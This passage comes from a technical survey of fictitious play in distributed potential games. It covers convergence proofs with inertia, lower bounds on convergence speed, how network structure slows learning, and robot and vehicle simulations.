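A constant α means that new behaviour outweighs old behaviour after a fixed number of rounds. With ordinary frequencies, an agent who has played B for 10,000 rounds must play A for another 10,000 before its frequency of A reaches 1/2. The convergence proof requires all N agents to repeat their actions by chance until their estimates catch up with those actions. If that takes t rounds, the probability of such a run is about ρ^(Nt), which shrinks so quickly as t grows that the run may never happen.

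Discounted frequencies cannot settle at a mixed equilibrium. If an agent's frequency of A is 1/2, the next round changes it by α/2, whatever the agent plays. Tracking errors also persist while agents keep switching, because recent changes are always still spreading between them. This method therefore works only if the actions themselves stop changing.

### The theorem and its conditions

Swenson, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *Fictitious Play with Inertia Learns Pure Equilibria in Distributed Games*, prove that actions converge to a pure equilibrium with probability 1 under three conditions:

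1. From every action profile, a best-response path leads to a pure equilibrium. At each step of the path, one agent switches to a best response and strictly gains.
2. Every pure equilibrium is strict.
3. For some fixed T, once the agents have repeated any profile for T rounds, their best responses to their estimates are also best responses to that profile.

Every potential game has the required paths, because each step raises Φ and there are finitely many profiles. An ordinal potential is enough, since only the sign of each gain matters. Game theorists call any game with such paths weakly acyclic. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), Young showed in 1993 that a related rule with inertia and finite memory converges in all weakly acyclic games.

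The paths are also necessary. A game without them has at least one start from which best-response play never ends (*On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, 2011). Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues (2024) give an example with two agents and three actions each in *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*. If both agents choose their first action, each gets 9, and this is the only pure equilibrium. If only one does, both get 0. If both choose among their other two actions, one gets 2 and the other gets 1, and the agent getting 1 can always gain by switching to the other of those two actions. Agents who both start with one of these two actions therefore cycle among the four resulting profiles and never try the first action.

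Such games are rare when there are more than two agents. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, consider all games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. As the number of actions grows, the share of these games in which best-response paths lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium tends to zero for two agents, about 98.7% for three and 99.998% for four.

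The network affects the theorem only through T. Suppose the three agents in the running example communicate along the line 1 – 2 – 3, with α = 1/2. Agent 1 sees agent 2's latest frequency but gets agent 3's one round late. After all three repeat a profile for three rounds, actions from before the repetition carry at most 1/8 of the weight in agent 1's estimate for agent 2 and at most 1/4 in its estimate for agent 3. Agent 1 prefers A if its estimates of the other two agents' frequencies of A sum to more than 2/3. The sum is at least 3/4 if either of them has been playing A, and at most 3/8 if neither has. Agent 1 therefore responds correctly to the repeated profile. The other agents do too, so T = 3. Two rounds would not be enough, because earlier actions could still carry half the weight in agent 1's estimate for agent 3.

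Histogram sharing provides such a T on any fixed, strongly connected network, because both the weight of old actions in the frequencies and the delays in the estimates shrink geometrically once the actions stop changing.

### The absorption proof

The simplest case is the rule in Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, where agents know everyone's last action and respond only to that, so T = 1. From any profile, there is a positive chance that the agents follow a best-response path to an equilibrium, with exactly one of them switching at each step. The general proof adds pauses for the estimates to catch up:

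1. **Lock-in.** Suppose the agents have repeated a strict equilibrium for T rounds. Each agent's part of it is now its only best response to its estimates. It therefore plays the same action whether it best-responds or repeats its last action, and the same is true in every later round.
2. **Holding still.** From any profile, all N agents may happen to repeat their actions for T − 1 more rounds. The probability of this is at least h = ρ^(N(T−1)).
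3. **One improvement.** If the profile is not an equilibrium, some agent can gain by switching. The probability that this agent best-responds while all the others repeat their actions is at least q = (1−ρ)ρ^(N−1).
4. **Reaching the end.** The agents alternate between holding still and making one improvement until they reach a pure equilibrium. They then hold still once more, which locks it in.

If the game has P profiles, the shortest path has at most P − 1 improvements. The agents therefore lock in an equilibrium within T · P rounds with probability at least

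p = (hq)^(P−1) · h

This bound holds whatever happened before, so the chance that k successive attempts all fail is at most (1−p)ᵏ, which tends to zero. The expected time to lock-in is at most T · P / p rounds.

Aydın and Eksin show that when an agent's estimates are close enough to an action profile, any action that is optimal under the estimates is also a best response to the profile. If several non-equilibrium actions are tied as best responses, however, one may look better than the others under the estimates. In a potential game this makes no difference, because all the tied actions raise Φ by the same amount. In other weakly acyclic games, it may be that only one of them leads towards an equilibrium, so the proof also requires the agent to choose that one with positive probability.

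### What the bound says about speed

The bound proves that the expected time is finite, but is far too large to be a useful estimate. For the three agents on the line with α = ρ = 1/2, we have N = 3, T = 3 and P = 8, so h = 1/64, q = 1/8 and p = 1/2⁶⁹. The bound is then about 10²² rounds.

Most of this bound comes from assuming that the path might visit all eight profiles. In this game, one improvement is enough to reach an equilibrium from any other profile, because the player in the minority can always gain by joining the majority. With one improvement instead of seven, the bound falls to about 200,000 rounds.

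Even that is pessimistic, because the agents don't need to pause and move in exactly the prescribed order. The expected time is easy to calculate if all three agents see the last round's actions and respond only to those, again with ρ = 1/2. If two agents play A, both want to keep it and the third wants to join them, which takes 2 rounds on average. If only one plays A, all three want to switch. Each then plays A or B with equal probability in the next round, and the expected time E satisfies

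E = 1 + (3/8) · E + (3/8) · 2

So E is 2.8 rounds, while the general bound for this case is about 17 million.

However, not every game has short paths. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) describes games with a common payoff in which best-response dynamics can take exponentially many steps from some starting points.

### What inertia adds and what strictness excludes

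The summation proof and the absorption proof need different things from the game and the estimates.

| | Summation proof | Absorption proof |
|---|---|---|
| Game | exact or weighted potential | best-response paths to pure equilibria |
| Pure equilibria | may have ties | must be strict |
| Estimates | errors shrink as play continues | correct after a profile has been repeated |
| Choice of actions | any tie-breaking rule, no randomness | random inertia |
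| Result | frequencies approach the set of equilibria | actions settle at a pure equilibrium |

The absorption proof requires much less of the estimates, which can be badly wrong while agents are switching as long as they become accurate when agents stop. In Aydın and Eksin's proof for links that fail at random, the probability that the agents learn a repeated profile is another factor in the bound.

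However, requiring strict equilibria excludes some simple engineering problems, such as the earlier game in which three robots choose between targets A and B and each gets 1 only if it is alone. In the equilibrium where robots 1 and 3 go to A and robot 2 goes to B, robot 3 is indifferent. Let x be the weight robot 3's estimates put on robot 1 going to B, and y the weight they put on robot 2 going to A. Robot 3 then expects x(1−y) from A and y(1−x) from B, so it prefers B whenever y is larger than x. If it sees both robots, x and y shrink by the same factor each round, so it keeps preferring B however long the robots repeat the profile, and the equilibrium doesn't lock in.

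An engineer can fix this by giving every robot a bonus of 0.01 for going to A. The game still has an exact potential, and its only pure equilibria, in which two robots go to A and one to B, are now strict. Another solution is to change the rule so that an agent keeps its last action whenever that is a best response. Arslan and Yüksel's version does this, so agents that reach an equilibrium stay there even if it isn't strict. But in the robots' case, leftover weights can still make the last action look worse, so the agents must know the others' actual last actions for this rule to work.

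Inertia also doesn't favour better equilibria. In the three-agent example, agents who have locked in all-B never leave it for all-A.

### Joint strategy fictitious play

In games with many agents, even calculating a best response can be hard. Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, avoid this by having each agent track payoffs instead of other agents' frequencies. For each of its own actions k, agent i keeps the average payoff that k would have earned against what the others actually did:

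Vᵢ(k,t+1) = Vᵢ(k,t) + [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ(t+1)) − Vᵢ(k,t)] / (t+1)

The player then best-responds by choosing the action with the highest average payoff. A driver with ten possible roads needs only ten averages, however many other drivers there are, but must be able to find out what payoffs the nine roads not taken would have given.

This is the same as best-responding to how often each *combination* of the others' actions has occurred. Ordinary fictitious play treats the agents as independent, so it also gives weight to combinations that have never occurred. With two agents, each has only one opponent, so the two rules are identical.

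Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, shows the difference with three agents who share a common payoff.

| Actions of agents 1, 2, 3 | Common payoff |
|---|---|
| ABA, BAA, AAB, BBB | 1 |
| AAA, BBA | 0 |
| ABB | −1 |
| BAB | −100 |

If the three agents start with AAA, each would gain by switching alone, so in ordinary fictitious play without inertia they all switch to BBB, a strict equilibrium. Each agent has now played A half the time. Agent 1 treats the others' actions as independent and calculates that if it plays B again, there is a 1/4 chance of BAB and a payoff of −100, so it goes back to A. But agent 2 has never played A in the same round that agent 3 played B. In joint strategy fictitious play, agent 1 finds that B would have earned 1 in both rounds, so it keeps playing B, and so do the others.

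Agents using joint strategy fictitious play without inertia never leave a strict equilibrium once they have played it. Each agent's equilibrium action had the highest average payoff before that round, and it is also the best response to the other agents' actions in that round. Each action's new average is a weighted average of its old average and the payoff it would have earned in that round, so the same action remains best.

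Marden and colleagues proved that joint strategy fictitious play with inertia converges to a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every ordinal potential game where no agent is indifferent between two of its own actions, whatever fixed actions the others take. This holds whether or not the agents discount old rounds.

### Convergence without discounting

Without discounting, the agents cannot wait for new play to outweigh the whole record, but Marden's proof shows that new play only has to outweigh a recent part of it. Suppose agent i last best-responded d rounds ago, by playing k, and has repeated k through inertia since. At that time k had the highest average, so only the last d rounds can have put another action ahead of it.

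Let g be the largest difference between any agent's payoffs, divided by the smallest nonzero difference and rounded up. If everyone repeats the current profile for more than gd rounds, those repetitions outweigh the d rounds. Any action that then looks better than k really is better against the current profile, so an agent who switches alone raises the potential, just as in the discounted proof. The number of repetitions needed from inertia does not grow with t.

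But the elapsed time can grow with t. If a profile has looked good for t rounds, the agents may keep choosing it for up to another gt rounds before anyone wants to leave. In the three-agent example, g = 4 and there are eight profiles, so the proof allows the round number to grow by a factor of 5⁸, or about 390,000, in a single attempt. Although the agents succeed with probability 1, the proof therefore gives no finite bound on the expected time.

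Marden calls inertia "simply a proof device" and reports that simulations often converge without it. But the result by Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues shows that inertia can be essential when two agents have many actions. The rule they study usually ends in a cycle, and it is exactly joint strategy fictitious play without inertia when agents consider only the last round.

### Tolls that improve the equilibrium

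Drivers who settle at an equilibrium may still spend more time in traffic than necessary. In the two-road example from the introduction, both drivers take the second road, although splitting up would reduce the total delay. Marden shows that a planner can correct this with a toll on each road r, measured in minutes, that depends on the number n of drivers using it:

toll = (n − 1) · [cᵣ(n) − cᵣ(n−1)]

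The toll equals the extra delay that one driver causes the others. With two drivers on the second road, each has a delay of 20 minutes plus a toll of 10, so each would rather take the first road, where the total is 21. In general, the tolls make Φ equal to minus the total delay.

Other equilibria could still have a higher total delay. But Marden proves that each road carries the same number of drivers in every pure equilibrium if the drivers choose among parallel roads, the costs including tolls never fall as traffic increases, and at least one equilibrium is strict. The drivers then minimise the total delay whichever pure equilibrium they reach.

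### Sending loads instead of histograms

Joint strategy fictitious play still requires agents to know what their other actions would have earned. In a congestion game, an agent can work this out from the number of agents using each resource, such as a road or a target. Swenson and colleagues use this to build a distributed version in which each message contains one number per resource instead of a row of frequencies for every agent.

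Each agent keeps a discounted record of its own use of each resource. The load on a resource is the sum of all agents' records for it. Agents estimate this load by feeding their records into the update for tracking the population's average play, again with doubly stochastic weights.

The published update, though, omits a factor of N, the number of agents. If three drivers all move from road 1 to road 2, the load on road 1 eventually falls from 3 to 0, but their estimates of it fall only to 2, because averaging divides the total change by N. Each agent should multiply the change in its record by N before adding it to its estimate.

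To choose an action, an agent subtracts its own record from its estimates, rounds the differences to whole numbers, and best-responds to them with probability 1 − ρ. Suppose the agents repeat a profile until every estimated load and every agent's own record are less than 1/4 away from their final values. Each difference is then off by less than 1/2, so rounding gives the exact number of other agents on each resource. This satisfies the theorem's condition on estimates.

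Before then, the agents may misjudge the costs. If a road has 1 driver on half of all days and 9 on the others, and the delay in minutes is the square of the number of drivers, the average delay is 41 minutes, but the delay at the average load of 5 drivers is only 25 minutes. This does not affect the theorem, which requires correct responses only once the actions have stopped changing.

Like the centroid rule, this method keeps messages small by combining the agents' records, but it doesn't force agents to share a strategy. Five robots can therefore settle at five different targets. Rounding also makes the method less sensitive to lost messages, which can leave a permanent error in the estimated loads. If that error stays below 1/2, the agents still round to the right whole numbers.

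## How fast is convergence, and how much does the network slow it?

Once all agents have settled on a strict equilibrium, their action frequencies converge to it at a rate of 1/t on any network. The time they take to settle varies widely. Two agents with six actions each can keep switching for more than four million rounds, and a message delay of one round can add two million.

### The rate after the last switch

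Suppose every agent plays its part of a strict equilibrium a* in every round after round S. The first S rounds then make up a share S/t of the record, so

f(t) − a* = (S/t) · (f(S) − a*) for every t ≥ S.

Doubling the number of rounds halves the distance to equilibrium, so cutting it from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many rounds. The formula for this distance does not include the agents' estimates, so the network can affect only what happens before the agents settle.

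Swenson and Kar prove the continuous-time counterpart. In every regular potential game, which means almost every potential game, and from almost every start, there is a constant c with

distance from x(τ) to the set of equilibria ≤ c · e^(−τ)

From almost every start, play converges to a strict equilibrium a*. From some time τ₀ onward, each agent's only best response is its equilibrium action, so play moves in a straight line toward a*, following dx/dτ = a* − x, and the distance to a* shrinks in exact proportion to e^(−τ). The distance is therefore at most c·e^(−τ) at all times, where c is the largest distance up to τ₀ multiplied by e^(τ₀). This constant grows exponentially with τ₀.

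This exponential rate is just the 1/t rate again, because the continuous clock advances by only about ln t in t rounds.

The result partly confirms a conjecture by Harris, who expected an exponential rate in every weighted potential game, with a constant that could depend on the whole path of play. Swenson and Kar's constant c depends only on the game and the starting point, but they have to exclude some starting points. For example, two agents who want to match and start with frequencies of A equal to 1 and 0 may reach the mixed equilibrium, stay there until τ = 20, and then move to all-A, which would require a c of the order of e²⁰. Since they may stay for any length of time, no single constant covers all the paths from that starting point.

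### A game that takes very long to settle

Panageas and colleagues built a family of two-agent games in which c is huge. Both agents receive the same payoff, and the version with four actions each looks like this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs from 1 to 7 form a spiral that starts in the lower left corner and winds inward. Each step along it changes only the row or only the column. The only equilibrium, pure or mixed, is the 7 at row 2 and column 3. Agents who start at the 1 and break ties in favour of the lowest-numbered action have to visit every payoff on the way:

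| Rounds | Row | Column | Payoff | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4–10 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 11–37 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 27 |
| 38–173 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 136 |
| 174–989 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 816 |
| 990 onward | 2 | 3 | 7 | forever |

The run that starts in round 38 shows why the agents are so slow. The column agent has just switched to column 2, against which row 2 yields 6 and row 3 yields 5. But the row agent responds to the whole record, and against the first 37 rounds row 3 would have yielded 136 in total and row 2 nothing. Row 2 closes this gap by only 1 per round, so it needs 136 rounds to catch up.

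The next wait is longer because the total it depends on has kept growing. By round 174, the row agent has played row 3 in 163 rounds, each adding 5 to the total for column 2. Column 3 starts from zero and has to make up 815 points, again one point at a time. Each wait is therefore several times as long as all play before it.

With six actions each, the same calculation puts the last switch in round 4,577,014. With eight, it comes after more than 100 billion rounds. The final wait grows roughly like (2n − 2)!, where n is the number of actions. Panageas and colleagues prove a lower bound of the order of

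4ⁿ · ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴

rounds before the frequencies come close to equilibrium. If the agents choose their first actions at random, they start at the 1 with probability 1/n², so the expected time is at least this bound divided by n². That hardly matters next to a factorial.

Convergence is slow however the agents break ties. A tie arises only when a new action has caught up with the old one, and one round later the new action is strictly better. The choice at a tie therefore directly changes the time of a switch by only one round, although later waits magnify the difference. In the four-action game, the last switch comes in round 553 if the agents always break ties in favour of the new action, and in round 1,026 if they always favour the old one. Daskalakis and Pan had earlier shown exponentially slow convergence in zero-sum games, but only when ties are broken in a way that slows play down.

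### Why the two results do not conflict

Swenson and Kar study convergence over time for a fixed game and starting point, while Panageas and colleagues compare games with increasing numbers of actions. In the four-action game, the column agent first plays column 3 in round 990 and plays it in every round after that. Its frequency of column 3 is then 1 − 989/t, which approaches 1 at a 1/t rate but reaches 99% only after 98,900 rounds.

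The continuous-time version from the same start makes its last switch at τ = ln 552, or about 6.3. After that, the column agent's frequency of column 3 is 1 − 552e^(−τ). With six actions, the coefficient rises from 552 to about 2.6 million. If play starts at the equilibrium, the constant c is zero, so c must depend on the start as well as on the game.

A start near the lower left corner leads to nearly the same sequence of switches at nearly the same times, so the slow starts fill a region of positive volume. A result that holds for "almost every start" therefore does not exclude this region.

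### What holds for every potential game

The summation proof gives a crude speed limit that needs no regularity. It bounds the sum of β(t)/(t+1) by 2L + C, where L is the largest absolute value of Φ and C = 3ᴺL. The numbers 1/(t+1) for the first T rounds add up to at least ln((T+2)/2). In at least one of those rounds, the equilibrium gap must therefore satisfy

β(t) ≤ (2L + C) / ln((T+2)/2)

For two agents and a Φ between −1 and 1, this guarantees that the gap is 0.1 or less at some point in roughly the first 10⁴⁸ rounds, but not that it stays that small afterwards.

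This bound is consistent with the spiral games even though it does not include the number of actions, because the payoffs in those games rise to 2n − 1 and so L grows with n. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the steps along the spiral shrink as n grows, and the lower bound applies only at increasingly fine accuracy. The time is exponential in the accuracy that the agents need, and adding actions makes it possible to build games where coarse accuracy is not enough.

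### Would a smoother rule be faster?

Fictitious play commits fully to the action with the best record. Letting agents mix their actions instead does not help them find the next step of the spiral soon enough to guarantee fast convergence. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) show this for follow-the-regularised-leader in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*. Under this rule, an agent chooses the mixed strategy that maximises its total past payoff minus a penalty, which typically favours spreading probability over several actions. Fictitious play is the extreme case with no penalty.

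In a variant of the spiral game with m actions per agent, such agents can need 2^(Ω(m log m)) rounds to come within 1/poly(m) of equilibrium, where Ω(m log m) is at least a constant times m log m and poly(m) is a fixed power of m. This holds for every penalty that treats all actions alike, including the one that produces the multiplicative weights rule. It also holds if the penalty's weight grows over time, up to order t^α for some α below 1. Actions further along the spiral fall behind in total payoff by an amount proportional to t, which eventually outweighs any such penalty, so the agents give these actions very little probability until play reaches them.

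Anagnostides and colleagues also prove an upper bound of exp(O(1/ε²)) rounds for reaching a 2ε-equilibrium. The bound holds for a broad class of learning rules, provided that the agents update in turn and change strategy only when they gain at least ε. Each change raises the potential by a minimum amount, which limits the number of changes. The wait between two changes is at most the time elapsed so far multiplied by a constant that depends on ε. Waits that grow in this way also slow the spiral, so the upper and lower bounds rest on the same mechanism.

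With more agents, the waiting can get worse even if each has only two actions. The profiles are then the corners of an n-dimensional cube, where n is now the number of agents. Anagnostides and colleagues use a "snake", a path along the cube's edges that never comes next to a corner it has already visited, except the one it just left. For three agents, the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110 is a snake. Every agent gets 1 at the snake's first corner, 2 at the second and so on, and 0 off the path. At each corner before the last, exactly one agent can gain by switching, and that switch leads to the next corner, so there are no shortcuts.

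The longest snakes visit a fixed fraction of all 2ⁿ corners, and play stays at the kth corner for at least (k − 1)! rounds, so the total number of rounds is doubly exponential in the number of agents. Anagnostides and colleagues call the rule fictitious play, but their agents add up each action's payoffs against the joint actions the others actually played. For more than two agents, this is joint strategy fictitious play without inertia, so the bound does not directly cover agents who treat the others' action frequencies as independent.

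### The contrast with zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play can converge slowly no matter how long it runs. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap to equilibrium shrinks like 1/√t, but Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a ten-action game where it shrinks only like t^(−1/3), with no ties after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that for every whole number k ≥ 2 there is a game where the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k), also with no ties after the first round.

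Continuous-time fictitious play converges at a rate of 1/t in all zero-sum games, as Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) recount in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, so the slowdown in those games comes from playing in discrete rounds. In a potential game, play in discrete rounds still converges at the 1/t rate whenever it approaches a strict equilibrium, because the agents stop switching actions.

### How a short delay becomes a long one

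In the three-agent example on a line, a message that arrives one round late causes agent 1 to play B one extra time. This doubles the number of rounds that agent 1's frequency takes to reach any given accuracy.

The spiral game magnifies delays much further. Suppose its two agents can communicate only through a third, who receives a constant payoff and relays their frequencies one round late. With four actions each and the same tie-breaking as before, the last switch moves from round 990 to round 1,463. Each agent notices one round late that it should switch, and in the meantime the old actions keep building up an advantage that the next action has to overcome. With six actions, the same one-round delay moves the last switch from round 4,577,014 to round 6,769,925, about 2.2 million rounds later.

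In both cases, the delay makes the wait about 48% longer. The number of rounds the network adds therefore depends on the game, so an engineer cannot measure it on one game and assume it for another. The network also multiplies the number of rounds in the general guarantee, because tracking errors of at most D/t add a fixed multiple of D to the numerator 2L + C, and the number of rounds is exponential in that numerator.

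### What 1/(1−λ) measures

When agents track the population's average play, the bound on their errors contains the factor 1/(1−λ), where λ limits how much of an error can survive one round of averaging. Over its whole life, an error of length 1 therefore adds up to at most

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1−λ)

The factor 1/(1−λ) is roughly the number of rounds for which a change in someone's play continues to distort the estimates. In fictitious play, each change is of order 1/t, so the tracking error is of order 1/((1−λ)t). If the factor is twice as large, the network may need twice as many rounds to reach the same accuracy in its estimates.

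Distributed optimisation uses the same measure. According to *Asymptotic Network Independence in Distributed Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019), most work in that field bounds the time a decentralised method takes by the centralised time multiplied by a factor that depends on the network, such as 1/(1 − λ). In fictitious play, the factor bounds the errors in the estimates, and the game determines how much those errors matter.

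The table below gives this factor for four networks with Metropolis weights. For comparison, it also gives the average age, in rounds, of the most outdated estimate in histogram sharing if agents weight their neighbours equally.

| Network | 1/(1−λ), 5 agents | 1/(1−λ), 50 agents | Age, 5 agents | Age, 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 2.2 | 190 | 2 | 576 |
| Star | 5 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
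| Line | 7.9 | 760 | 9 | 2,304 |

The line network is slow under both methods, with a factor that grows like N². For a closely related choice of weights, *Linear Time Average Consensus on Fixed Graphs and Implications for Decentralized Optimization* (2014) proves that the factor grows no faster than order N² on any connected network.

The star is fast for histogram sharing, because the hub receives every agent's histogram directly and can pass it on after one round. It is much slower for tracking an average. For every record to count equally, the weights that all agents give the hub must add up to 1. The other N − 1 agents can therefore give it an average weight of at most 1/(N − 1), so they put most of their weight on their own figures. *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (2017) notes the same problem with Metropolis weights at a hub.

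*Asymptotic Network Independence* nevertheless lists the star among the networks whose 1 − λ doesn't shrink as they grow. Other weights make this possible. If every outer agent gives half its weight to the hub, the differences between outer agents halve in every round, however many there are. But the hub's own record then gets far more than an equal share of the weight, so the agents no longer track the population's average.

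An engineer who can choose the links can avoid the trade-off by using an expander, a network with few links per agent but many routes between any two parts. As an expander grows, its 1 − λ stays above a fixed positive number. *Network Topology* recommends expanders because they need few rounds and few messages per round.

### Fifty robots choosing a direction

Eksin and Ribeiro compared two kinds of network in their simulations of robots choosing a direction. They made geometric networks by placing 50 robots at random on a square with sides of 1 metre and linking those less than 0.3 metres apart. They then made a small-world network from each geometric network by reconnecting its links to random robots with probability 0.2. This gave them 50 pairs of networks.

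| | Geometric | Small-world |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rounds to agreement | 228 | 100 |
| Runs without agreement after 500 rounds | 18 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Mean diameter | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Mean distance between robots, in links | 2.27 | 1.96 |

The small-world network was faster in all but one pair, but the size of its advantage is less certain because Eksin and Ribeiro do not state how they handled failed runs when calculating the means. If each failed run counts as 500 rounds, successful runs averaged about 75 rounds on geometric networks and 56 on small-world networks. In that case, the random links would mainly reduce failures and would increase speed only modestly.

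These times are also a poor measure of how fast messages travel, because the robots used the rule in which each agent averages only its neighbours' records and relays nothing. On a geometric network, a robot sees only nearby robots, and a cluster of them can keep reinforcing one another's choice of direction. Random links give each robot a more representative sample of the team. The robots also shared their estimates of the target direction over the same network, so a better network helped with both the records and the estimates.

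### Five vehicles choosing targets

Swenson and colleagues measured convergence times for five aerial vehicles that had to spread out over five targets. A vehicle got a payoff only if it was alone at its target, and closer targets gave higher payoffs. The vehicles used joint strategy fictitious play with inertia and tracked the load on each target by averaging over the network. The means below come from 50 runs per setting with a discount rate of α = 0.2. The values of λ assume Metropolis weights.

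| Network | Diameter | λ | Rounds, ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 25 | 38 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.54 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 37 |
| Line | 4 | 0.87 | 146 | 148 | 162 | 104 |
| Star | 2 | 0.80 | 404 | 430 | 364 | 245 |

The ring converges almost as fast as the complete network, and equally fast at ρ = 0.8, although each vehicle has only two neighbours. The line takes nearly seven times as long as the complete network at ρ = 0.2, which is roughly consistent with its factor of 7.9.

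The star is slower than its diameter or λ would predict. At ρ = 0.2, it takes 13 times as long as the ring, which has the same diameter, and almost three times as long as the line, even though its lower λ should make it faster than the line. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences. If the standard deviation of the times is about equal to their mean, as it would be if the vehicles had the same small probability of success in every round, the standard errors at ρ = 0.2 are about 57 rounds for the star and 21 for the line.

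Swenson and colleagues do not state which weights they used, and poorly chosen weights could slow the star. Making all agents change their estimates more slowly would not explain the order, however, because if every agent takes the mean of its Metropolis average and its previous estimate, 1 − λ halves on the ring, the star and the line alike. Swenson and colleagues also do not say whether the simulations included the factor of N missing from the published update. Without it, the estimated loads would be wrong even after the vehicles stopped switching, and λ would not measure that error.

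Another possibility is that the star makes the vehicles react at the same time. The four outer vehicles all get their information from the hub, so they may see the same free target at once and collide there. If so, more inertia should help, and raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the star's time from 404 rounds to 245, while the complete network slows from 22 to 38. But the line network speeds up too, and inertia would help on any slow network by giving the estimates time to catch up. Comparing the star with other networks that have the same λ would help separate these explanations.

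The vehicles' total payoff at the equilibrium they reached was similar on all four networks, so in this game a poor network slowed convergence but did not lead the vehicles to worse targets.

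## What happens when payoffs are uncertain or interests only nearly aligned?

If agents learn their payoffs as they play and their beliefs converge to a common belief, the frequencies of agents' actions under fictitious play approach an equilibrium of the game that this belief describes. If payoffs only nearly fit a potential function, the frequencies end up close to an equilibrium when the mismatch is small enough, but the theory guarantees much less when it is larger.

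### Payoffs that depend on an unknown state

Eksin and Ribeiro let payoffs depend on a state of the world θ, such as the positions of targets that robots can measure only roughly. For each θ, the payoffs uᵢ(a, θ) have an exact potential Φ(a, θ). Agent i has a belief about θ, a probability distribution over states. It averages its payoffs over this belief, then chooses a best response to its estimates of the others' behavior.

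Suppose the beliefs converge to a common belief μ. Averaging the potential equation over μ shows that the game with payoffs averaged over μ also has an exact potential, the average of Φ(a, θ). By the theorem, the frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria of this averaged game if the network is strongly connected, the initial estimates are correct, and each agent's belief is within O(log t / t) of μ in total variation. The total variation distance between two beliefs is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event.

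The condition on beliefs enters the proof in the same place as the tracking error. Let R be the most that an agent's gain from switching between two actions can vary from one state to another. An agent whose belief is at distance v from μ misjudges such a gain by at most Rv. If its estimates are also off by up to ε(t), its loss in the averaged game is at most

2Kε(t) + Rv

where K is the Lipschitz constant from the summation proof. That proof only needs the losses divided by t to have a finite sum, and the sum of log t / t² is finite. Because the two errors simply add up, an engineer can design the way agents learn the state separately from the way they track one another.

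The rate log t / t is stricter than necessary, because the robustness theorem of Swenson and colleagues only requires the losses to tend to zero. Simple ways of learning can fail to reach that rate. A robot that averages t noisy measurements of a target's position typically has an error proportional to 1/√t. If its belief is a bell curve around that average, the total variation distance to the truth never shrinks, because the curve gives the exact position probability zero. But if payoffs are bounded and change smoothly with position, the payoff errors shrink roughly like 1/√t, and the summation proof still works.

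### Agreeing on a wrong belief

The common belief μ does not have to be correct, because the proof uses the potential averaged over μ and does not involve the true state.

For example, suppose that in the three-agent game a match on A gives each agent 2 if the state is good and −1 if it is bad, while a match on B always gives each agent 1. The agents initially assign the good state probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. They average their beliefs with doubly stochastic weights and converge to 0.9. They then expect 1.7 from each match on A, so all-A is a strict equilibrium of the averaged game. If the state is bad, each agent gets −2 per round at all-A and would get 0 by switching alone. They stay at all-A because they don't use the payoffs they receive to update their beliefs.

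If all the private information arrives at the start, averaging makes the agents' beliefs agree exponentially fast. However, Eksin and Ribeiro note that the shared belief may differ from the one Bayes' rule would give for the pooled evidence. If the agents instead keep receiving informative measurements, their beliefs concentrate on the true state, and the limit is an equilibrium of the true game.

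Until their beliefs agree, the agents are not playing a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent also takes into account how the others' information affects their choices. Eksin and Ribeiro avoid that concept because computing the equilibrium requires knowing everyone's payoffs and which agent knows what.

### Five robots and five targets

Eksin and Ribeiro tested histogram sharing with five robots that start near the centre of a field and have to cover five targets 1 to 1.4 metres from it. A robot gets a payoff only if it is alone at its target, and closer targets pay more. In every round, each robot measures the positions of all the targets, with an error that has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, then chooses a target and moves 0.02 metres towards it. In the run they plot, which used a star network, the robots covered all five targets within 100 rounds.

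In 40 of 50 runs, the robots reached the best assignment, the same one that a central planner with everyone's measurements would choose. Its total payoff is 4.25, compared with 4.20 in the worst run, where two robots had swapped targets. (These totals fit a payoff of 1 divided by the distance. The formula printed in the paper divides by the squared distance, which would give 3.70 and 3.62.)

The robots did better than the theory guarantees. Every assignment of one robot to each target is an equilibrium, because a robot that switches would share a target and get nothing. The worst such assignment has a total of only 3.57.

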